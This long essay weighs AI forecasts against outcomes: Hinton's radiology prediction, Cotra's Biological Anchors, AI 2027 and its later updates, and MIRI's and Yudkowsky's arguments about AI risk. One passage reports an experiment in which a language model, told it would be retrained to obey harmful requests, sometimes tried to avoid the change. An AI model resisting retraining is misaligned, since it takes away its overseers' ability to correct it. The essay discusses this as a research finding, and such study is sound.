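It is harder to tell whether AI has replaced a profession than who won a chess match. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists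 within five years, or ten at most, and both deadlines have now passed.

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over those ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job openings, and about a fifth of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before.

Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, mentions Hinton's advice alongside a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. That shortage does not count against Hinton, because technicians operate the scanners and he was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

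In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026 he called the forecast "way early". But neither of the reasons he gave for his mistake, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes in full, concerns slow progress in AI. They therefore cast doubt on the idea that the forecast was merely early and that AI will still replace radiologists.

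His first reason was that "healthcare is elastic". As AI made reading scans faster and cheaper, hospitals did more scans. Radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose that AI had cut the time needed for each scan by 20% over the same period (an invented figure). The total reading time would then be:

1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00

In that case radiologists would have as much reading to do as before. AI was one cause of the extra scans, but Americans were also getting older and more of them had health insurance.

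Hinton's second reason was that he had misunderstood the job. His model of a radiologist was a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only interpreted scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. These other duties explain why the profession would survive, but not why it grew. If reading scans took 60% of the working week and AI took over all of it, a hospital with ten radiologists would need only four. The profession grew because of demand and because AI had not taken over the reading.

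Part of the reason AI hadn't replaced radiologists is legal. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if AI missed a tumour. Those rules would have kept a program from replacing radiologists even if it read every scan better than they did.

For the same reason, the number of radiologists is a poor measure of how well AI reads scans. Regulators have approved many AI tools for particular kinds of scan, but approval doesn't show that a tool beats a radiologist across all kinds. Hinton said only that AI is "now becoming" a replacement for people who just interpret scans. According to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026), he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists do the rest of the job and advise on the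 hardest cases.

Hinton was wrong about the date for the narrow task of reading scans, though he may yet be right about the direction. He was also wrong about the form of the change to the profession, because he assumed that a machine that could do one task would replace people who do several. His new forecast, in which AI reads the scans and radiologists remain, predicts a different outcome from the old one.

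Hinton's 2016 argument was about a machine that could recognise images. A defender could make the broader forecast that radiologists will go once AI can do everything they do, and Herpfer agrees that the job would disappear then. That forecast requires a machine that can also advise, monitor and operate.

Following the advice would have been a mistake. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022, just as the first deadline passed. That doctor would have had little trouble finding work.

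### How Biological Anchors produced a date

Unlike Hinton, Cotra offered a calculation that others could check. She was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, and in 2020 she wrote a 169-page report on when "transformative AI" would arrive. She defined this as AI that would raise the growth of the world economy from 2% or 3% a year to 20% or 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 20% a year, the economy doubles in less than four years. Cotra gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and her median estimate was around 2050.

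Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. She based her estimate on several biological "anchors". The main ones combined the computing power of the human brain with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another, much larger anchor was the total computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. She spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

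Then she estimated how fast the supply would grow. That depends on how much companies spend, how quickly chips get cheaper, and algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that achieve the same result with less computation. If effective computing power multiplies by *g* each year, the wait is:

years = log(required / available) / log(g)

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander put the required increase in effective computing power at about twelve orders of magnitude. He compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with data that the research group Epoch AI had collected since. The forecasters had expected that power to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

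The table divides the twelve orders of magnitude by each growth rate, starting from 2020.

| Growth in effective computing power | Factor per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Correcting only the physical computing power | 4.7 | 17.9 | about 2038 |
| Correcting only the algorithms | 8.3 | 13.1 | about 2033 |
| Correcting both | 10.7 | 11.7 | about 2032 |

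This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model. Her median was later than the date in the first row partly because she expected spending growth to slow. But the calculation shows how much of the error came from assumptions about algorithms. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version in 2025, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based the 30% mainly on one study of programs that classify images, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she thought that people improve faster on a narrow test than they would on transformative AI. Later research suggested the reverse. Progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and can be ten times as fast on hard ones. Even the unadjusted 68% would have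 brought the date forward only to about 2038.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, but she still used a single number for it where she could have used a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, made this criticism two years after the report came out. If Cotra had given equal weight to improvements of 30%, 68% and 200% a year, the simple calculation would have put a third of her probability on about 2033, and readers would have seen how much the forecast depended on its least certain input.

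### Was algorithmic progress the real problem?

Some critics think Alexander let Cotra off lightly. They argue that anyone can extrapolate growth in spending, and that the hard part was estimating how much computation transformative AI needs. Her method for one of those estimates supports their argument. To judge how far AI methods lagged behind the brain, Cotra looked at how other machines compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She concluded that AI methods were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they had little to do with the state of AI in 2020.

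Alexander's defence was that the anchors hardly affect the date, and the arithmetic mostly bears him out. At the growth rate Cotra expected, a requirement ten times too high delays the date by 1 / log₁₀(3.6), or 1.8 years. To move the first row of the table from 2042 to 2032 by changing the requirement alone, it would have to be too high by a factor of:

3.6¹⁰ ≈ 370,000

An error that large is possible, since her anchors were much further apart than that. But the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the result.

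But a small effect on the date doesn't show that the estimated computation requirement was right. The critics are right that this part of the forecast is untested, since nobody can measure how much computation transformative AI needs until somebody builds it. Alexander judged that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it feels like it has left to go, but the second part is an impression.

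Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, had expected dates earlier than 2050 because he thought that if the existing approach was so slow, researchers would probably invent a new one before then. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but attributes them to the existing approach improving faster than Cotra had assumed. Others count the 2024 models that reason at length before answering as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, but Alexander considers that change too small. They disagree about how different a method has to be to count as new, which Yudkowsky's forecast did not specify.

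A commenter on Alexander's post suggested that social pressure might have already settled roughly what the answer should be, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do, not to dishonesty. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and said that the change came mostly from more thought and discussion, not from events. Opinion around her was moving in the same direction.

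Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's comments that she had little room to adjust the number, because hers was the only usable study. The commenter answered that her 2022 revision made about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised algorithmic progress, so she could have adjusted other parts. That is a fair objection, but it shows only that she could have steered the result. The suspicion is almost impossible to test afterwards, but forecasters can reduce it by choosing their inputs before they see the resulting date, as some of the people behind *AI 2027* now try to do.

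### A date that has not arrived

Cotra's forecast has not failed, since her median is more than twenty years away and the world economy is not growing at anything like 20% a year. Alexander finds a date in the 2050s implausible because most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But those dates are themselves forecasts, and one of the best known comes from *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. If progress stalls in 2028, Cotra's date could prove more accurate than these earlier ones. Some people who use her strict economic definition still expect transformative AI around 2045.

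Data have already shown that her growth rate for algorithms was far too low. This error counts against her calculation whatever happens in 2050, just as Hausfather's team could judge a wrong input separately from the warming.

Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defended the method at the time as the best estimate available. A follow-up made the weaker claim that the method was "about bounding, not pinpointing" the date. But Crox's recalculated date of 2030 falls inside the earliest tenth of Cotra's range, so if it proves correct, even her bounds will look too narrow.

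### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In its scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company early that year and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. The medians can be later because the possible dates for AI's arrival extend much further after the most likely year than before it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, said that the timeline resembled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Grading 2027 as the date they all expected would therefore misrepresent their forecasts.

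*AI 2027* included many smaller predictions that came due sooner. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the scenario. Overall, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
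| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score rose 2.5 points from 72%, but the authors had expected a rise of 13 points. Most of their descriptions were more accurate than their numbers. For instance, AI agents became useful to programmers, as they had predicted, while people made little use of agents that book trips and order food.

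To turn a pace into a date, we can stretch the calendar. The start of 2027 is 21 months after the scenario came out. At 65% of the pace, those months become:

21 / 0.65 = 32 months

That puts the start of the takeoff in late 2027 and its end in mid-2029. The adjusted dates were slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because growth in computing power and human labour was expected to slow.

The 65% figure is less firm than it sounds because it depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors got it by averaging the scores for whole categories of prediction. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative. That reason is sensible, but they chose the weights after seeing the results.

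In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 coding scores, which they had predicted badly. They also recorded errors about the form events would take. In the scenario, China's government merges its AI companies' work in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring chips, but nothing of the kind seems to have happened. Chinese models were, however, about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the scenario's six.

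The August update also changed what the authors were forecasting. From then on, their dates assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They stated this assumption in advance, so it isn't an excuse for a missed forecast. But if governments or companies deliberately slow development, nobody will be able to grade those dates.

### From late 2029 back to 2027

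Kokotajlo's dates moved later after the scenario came out and then earlier again. The table uses two milestones. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It has a superhuman AI researcher, the more demanding milestone, when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

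| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The first two dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the others from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In the November update, every author said a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

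They changed their minds mainly because of a report on 5 November from METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

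The same kind of speed-up had been one of the scenario's worst-scoring predictions. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start, not slow growth since. The estimate of the speed-up went from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it within a few months, which makes it an unreliable basis for a date.

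It is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, said the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Lifland and colleagues got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028 from several methods, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because many of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress turns out to be unusual, those methods will all be wrong.

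In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) thought the new dates moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that many people were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Kokotajlo's group had given less than a 4% chance to the result METR reported, so either their model predicted progress that was too slow or METR's estimate is too high. As of late 2026, the events that gave the scenario its name have not happened, but they are not due until 2027.

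### Errors in both directions

Simon, Good and Hinton all expected too much too soon, but many AI forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the next five years. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did in late 2022. He was also wrong about form, because the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted had not appeared by 2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledges.

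Cotra has underestimated the pace of AI progress more than once. On 14 January she made predictions for 2026, and by 5 March she thought the ones about software engineering were already much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 but changed his mind in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

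The public forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, have moved both earlier and later. In the spring of 2022, after a run of impressive new models, the median date for a "weakly general" AI system moved from about 2042 to about 2028. It had hardly changed by July 2026, when it was August 2028. The median for a more demanding "general AI system" was about 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, so the predicted date was about six years away both times. Neither question had resolved by then, so these changes show how opinion moved but not which forecasts were right. The July forecasts also came before METR's report.

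Forecasters can overestimate AI progress on one measure and underestimate it on another in the same year. In a survey about 2025, they predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by December, and it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI argued that overshooting on benchmarks gave forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 did tend to predict higher scores. But a person can expect AI to ace every test and still think it is decades from doing most jobs, because the tests leave out much of the work, so a poor benchmark forecast is little evidence about whether that person's date for human-level AI is right.

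## What missed dates imply for arguments about AI

Most people who argue about when powerful AI will arrive care about the date because of what they expect to happen next. Some of them think AI will kill everyone. That prediction doesn't depend on a particular year, and its best-known defenders say they can't name one. Critics reply that a prediction without a date can never be proved wrong, and that one of those defenders named years when he was younger and got them wrong.

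### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, MIRI distinguishes easy calls, such as that a technology is coming, from hard calls, such as the date. Its argument has four steps:

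1. People can know that a technology is coming and will matter without knowing when.
2. Smarter-than-human AI is such a technology, and it would be lethally dangerous.
3. Nobody can reliably predict when it will arrive.
4. If we wait for a reliable date we may act too late, so we should act without one.

For the first step, MIRI cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. The first test came six years later, but Szilard could not have given that date in his letter. For the third step, MIRI cites Metaculus, where the forecast date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Dates are hard to predict, but forecasters have not kept moving this one much earlier. In July 2026 it was still 2032.

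Szilard is a convenient example because he was right. The philosopher Toby Ord used a related story, in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933 and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. *Failures in technology forecasting?* objected that Ord and Yudkowsky rested important beliefs on a few such cases. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentioned two counterexamples, Thomas Malthus's predictions of a population catastrophe and the Y2K computer bug. We would have to count the failed predictions too, as with famous crash calls.

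Szilard's question wasn't easy for other physicists to judge either. Enrico Fermi, who later ran the first nuclear reactor, at one point put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10% and called it remote. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* thought this helped MIRI's case, because an expert who says "remote" and means 10% will mislead listeners. That is a good reason not to take comfort in experts' vague words. But Fermi's low estimate also shows that the question was hard, and physicists needed experiments to answer it. MIRI's second step needs the same kind of support, which Szilard's story doesn't provide.

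Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book gave too little evidence for the claim in its title. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that they were insisting on only one kind of evidence. The reader has a point, since nobody could observe human extinction and then report it. But people who make a claim they can't test directly should say what else would count against it.

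Researchers can check some consequences of MIRI's claim sooner. If capable AI systems tend to protect their goals from correction, weaker systems should sometimes do so too. In one experiment, researchers told a language model trained to be harmless that they would retrain it to obey harmful requests, and it sometimes tried to avoid the change. Some campaigners called this a clear warning of disaster. Others answered that the model was protecting the good behaviour its makers had wanted. The experiment would have been a better test if both sides had written down their predictions beforehand.

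Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say that his theory is about AI very different from today's, so it should predict little about the next few years. That may excuse a lack of short-term successes, but it also leaves the theory without the record of successful predictions that Meehl called money in the bank. Yudkowsky has sometimes accepted short-term tests. In a late 2021 conversation with Ngo, he granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a rival view of how AI would develop.

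He has not avoided dates entirely. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. He says his position on timing is "I don't know", but his critics reasonably read a date of around 2028 to 2030 into these remarks.

### Dates that have already passed

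Critics who point to Yudkowsky's older predictions argue roughly as follows:

1. He gave dates for world-changing or catastrophic technology.
2. The dates passed and the technology did not arrive.
3. A forecaster whose dates fail has misunderstood the cause.
4. So we should discount his warnings about AI now.

In 1999, when he was barely 20, he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and a self-improving AI in 2020. About two years later he guessed that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

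The third step is true only if the forecaster derived the date from the mechanism in question. Yudkowsky's early dates depended on the claim that a small team could build AI by writing a program that improved itself. His claim that such an AI would be dangerous doesn't imply anything about when somebody will build it. A delay is equally likely whether or not the AI would be dangerous, so the delay alone is not evidence about the danger.

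Suppose that in 2000 someone gave the small-team claim a 50% chance. If it was true, the AI had an 8% chance of arriving each year, and if it was false, 1%. By the updating rule used for silent years, belief in the claim after 20 years without such an AI should be:

0.92²⁰ / (0.92²⁰ + 0.99²⁰) = 0.189 / (0.189 + 0.818) = 19%

How a person's belief in the danger changes depends on why they held it. In the last row of the table, the person thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being dangerous if a small team can build it, because it would then appear without warning, and a 30% chance if a small team can't.

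| Belief | In 2000 | In 2020, with no such AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small team can build it | 50% | 19% |
| It would be dangerous, however it is built | 55% | 55% |
| It would be dangerous, mainly if a small team builds it | 55% | 39% |

The missed dates give people reason to doubt their fear of AI if they feared it because they expected it to come suddenly from a small team, but much less reason if they would fear it however it was built.

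Missed dates can also be evidence about a forecaster's judgement, which matters to anyone who relies on that judgement instead of assessing the danger themselves. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He thought people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers.

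Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the worst examples were youthful opinions and that he had publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone and then devote years of work to it, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. He also conceded that he had picked his examples because they were unflattering. The old predictions are a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's confidence, but they are no substitute for examining his arguments. Shariatmadari, who brought up another failed prediction about nanotechnology, also wrote that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

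### Language models instead of a self-improving program

Critics also argue that the early arguments about AI risk described a different kind of machine and so don't apply to today's systems. Early writers often imagined an idealised mathematical reasoner, or a more powerful version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could modify its own rules. Today's leading systems are language models, which large companies train with huge amounts of text and hardware.

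That conclusion follows only for the claims that needed the old form.

| Early claim about AI | Did it need a small self-improving program? | What language models suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One project will suddenly overtake the rest | Mostly | Several companies are close together so far |
| There will be no warning from weaker systems | Yes | People have used and tested weaker systems for years |
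| AI will take instructions too literally | Partly | Models usually understand what people mean |
| AI with the wrong goals will resist correction | No | Disputed, but researchers can test it now |

The third row has caused a long argument. Some critics say GPT-4's good grasp of human values should make MIRI more optimistic about controlling AI. MIRI's supporters answer that they always expected a clever AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to care. If that is what they meant, GPT-4 is weak evidence against them. But an AI that understands instructions is at least easier to instruct, so anyone who worried about misunderstanding should worry somewhat less.

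Garfinkel's critique was mainly about the first two rows. He said that in the 2000s Yudkowsky was very confident that progress would be sudden, happen in one place and need little computing power. Garfinkel thought the arguments for this had large gaps at the time. Several people became more sympathetic to the idea of gradual progress after others published counterarguments, which suggests that the earlier confidence was premature.

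One defender replied that sudden progress is still likely, but that the danger never depended on its being sudden. He thinks it hardly matters whether AI takes a week or four years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The difference matters a good deal to the second row, however, because researchers could study failures and governments could pass laws in four years but not in a week.

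Another researcher defended Yudkowsky's record by saying that anyone who starts a new field will make mistakes, and that people should defer to pioneers mainly about which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but replied that AI safety researchers already took the risk seriously and now needed to know whether its probability was nearer 5% or 99%. The fact that someone was first to notice a danger is poor evidence of how likely it is.

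Yudkowsky has admitted that deep learning advanced much faster and earlier than his position in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson had implied. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than he had argued. He may be right about that, but he was still wrong about how AI would develop, and a grader should record the error even if it makes Yudkowsky more worried.

### When the slowdown is late

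Sceptics of rapid AI progress have missed dates too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. That is growth of about 19% a year until 2030 and 6% a year after that.

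The slowdown did not happen. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the superforecasters' figure for 2030 was already too low.

A sceptic could say that the slowdown is merely late, and would have a good mechanism to point to. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. After ten years it would be:

$1 billion × 3¹⁰ = $59 trillion

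That is about half of the world's annual output, so spending has to slow down at some point. The slowdown is the sceptics' own easy call, and its date is as hard to predict as the date of MIRI's. A slowdown also wouldn't prove the sceptics right about everything, since AI could become dangerous before the money runs out, or keep improving afterwards through better algorithms.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

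After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, its organisers compared people's accuracy with how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between the two, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. If the people with the best short-term records had shared a view of the long-term risks, that would have been a reason to trust it.

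The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. On average, they gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, while the experts gave 24.6%. On one of these tests, the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, which is a reason to doubt that the experts understood technology better in general.

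| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which improved their accuracy on AI and reduced it on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

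Given the lack of correlation, neither side can use this tournament to claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But the result doesn't prove that every view of the long-term risk is equally good. Participants differed little in skill, many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and the typical participant failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

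Even a very informative answer would leave the two groups far apart. Suppose that by 2030 something happens that is 20 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. The concerned group should then move from 20% to 83%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 2.3%. The sceptics would have revised their estimate correctly and would still think a catastrophe unlikely.

### Acting without a date

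MIRI's last step, that we should act without a date, depends on what it costs to be early and what it costs to be late. Suppose that safety measures cost $20 billion a year. If dangerous AI arrives, having them in place reduces the expected damage by $1 trillion. Waiting another year saves $20 billion but risks being unprepared, so it breaks even when the chance of arrival that year is:

20 / 1,000 = 2%

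| Chance that the AI arrives in a given year | Saved by waiting that year | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| 2% | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $100 billion |

Someone who puts the chance of arrival at 5% and someone who puts it at 30% disagree about the date, but both should act now. If the measures take three years to set up, the relevant figure is the chance of arrival three years from now, so a rising hazard strengthens the case for starting early.

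Early measures may also suit the wrong kind of AI. If there is a 50% chance that they will work on the AI that eventually arrives, the break-even point doubles to 4%. Garfinkel has pointed out how hard it is to find anything people could have done at the start of farming or industry that would have had a foreseeably good effect today. That is a reason to prefer measures that would help with many kinds of AI.

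The $1 trillion figure matters more than the date. The concerned group's 20% is about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%, so if the $1 trillion reflects the concerned group's estimate, the sceptics' equivalent is about $6 billion. That is less than the measures' cost for one year, so the sceptics would not pay for them even if they were certain that the AI was coming this year. MIRI is right that we don't need to know the date before acting, but this will persuade only people who already accept that the danger is substantial.

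### False alarms and trust

Someone who acts early on a forecast may have to explain why nothing happened. Scott Alexander argued in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* that a run of false alarms does not make the next warning false. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe, and repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings about AI because earlier models turned out to be safe.

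As with silent years, a false alarm should reduce our trust in a cautious forecaster less than in a confident one. Suppose we give even odds to two theories, one with a 2% chance of disaster at each step and one with no chance. After three safe steps, our belief in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%. In another of Alexander's examples, a confident pundit says there is a 90% chance that the election winners will become dictators, and we think there is almost none. If we trust the pundit as much as ourselves, we should start by putting the chance at about 45%. After three normal terms, we should put it at 0.09%.

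Alexander limits his argument to dangers that grow over time, such as a rising drug dose or an ageing politician's risk of dementia. He includes AI because it keeps getting more powerful. But it is less certain that every sufficiently powerful AI is dangerous than that every drug is toxic at some dose. If safety methods improve as fast as AI does, the danger might stay level or fall. His argument gives a good reason not to ridicule a modest warning, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is growing.

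People lose trust in those who warn too early, as the first housing pessimists found. The evidence that this is happening with AI is mostly anecdotal. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount AI warnings because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world", but he gave no measurements to support this impression.

A supporter of AI safety work who doubted Roose's claim asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had failed, and got none that qualified. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared the supporter's views. The supporter did find calls for rules that now look too strict. A 2023 report from The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed heavy requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although Meta had probably already released one above that threshold.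 Many people will remember both strict proposals and failed predictions of disaster as false alarms, although they are different things.

The same writer said that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, the criticism will be fair and safety advocates will have cried wolf. More people who issue warnings should set a similar deadline.

The title of *AI 2027* caused a similar dispute. Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that putting the year in the title would attract short-term attention but damage the authors' credibility once 2027 came. One of the authors, who had once preferred the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", replied that they had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected then.

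Others defended putting the year in the title. They said it attracted readers, and that people who expect AI so soon should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they were wrong. That is a good argument for publishing a date, but a title has no room for probabilities. Many readers will treat 2027 as a deadline, although the authors' medians were later. With a median year in the title, there would at least have been an even chance, by the authors' own estimates, that AI would arrive by then.

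### What an AI timeline should state in advance

An AI timeline usually concerns one event, which makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. A guest interviewed by the Future of Life Institute said that about 90 of every 100 predictions made with 90% confidence should come true, but that giving everything a 50% chance is an easy way to look accurate by this measure. So a timeline should include many precise milestones as well as a final date. The table shows what an invented forecaster might publish at the start of 2027.

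| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI can do 90% of the jobs on a published list for no more than people cost |
| Judge | Three named economists, who vote every December |
| Dates | 10% by the end of 2029, 50% by 2033, 80% by 2045, and 20% later or never |
| Mechanism | More effective computing power lets AI do more jobs |
| Inputs | Computing power must grow a millionfold and is growing eightfold a year |
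| Milestone | AI can do 30% of the jobs after the first thousandfold, in 2030 |
| Condition | If governments limit training, 50% by 2045 instead |

The forecaster should also say what counts as a limit on training, or any new law could be used to excuse a missed date. The dates in the third row should allow for the chance of a limit, so that graders can score them whatever governments do.

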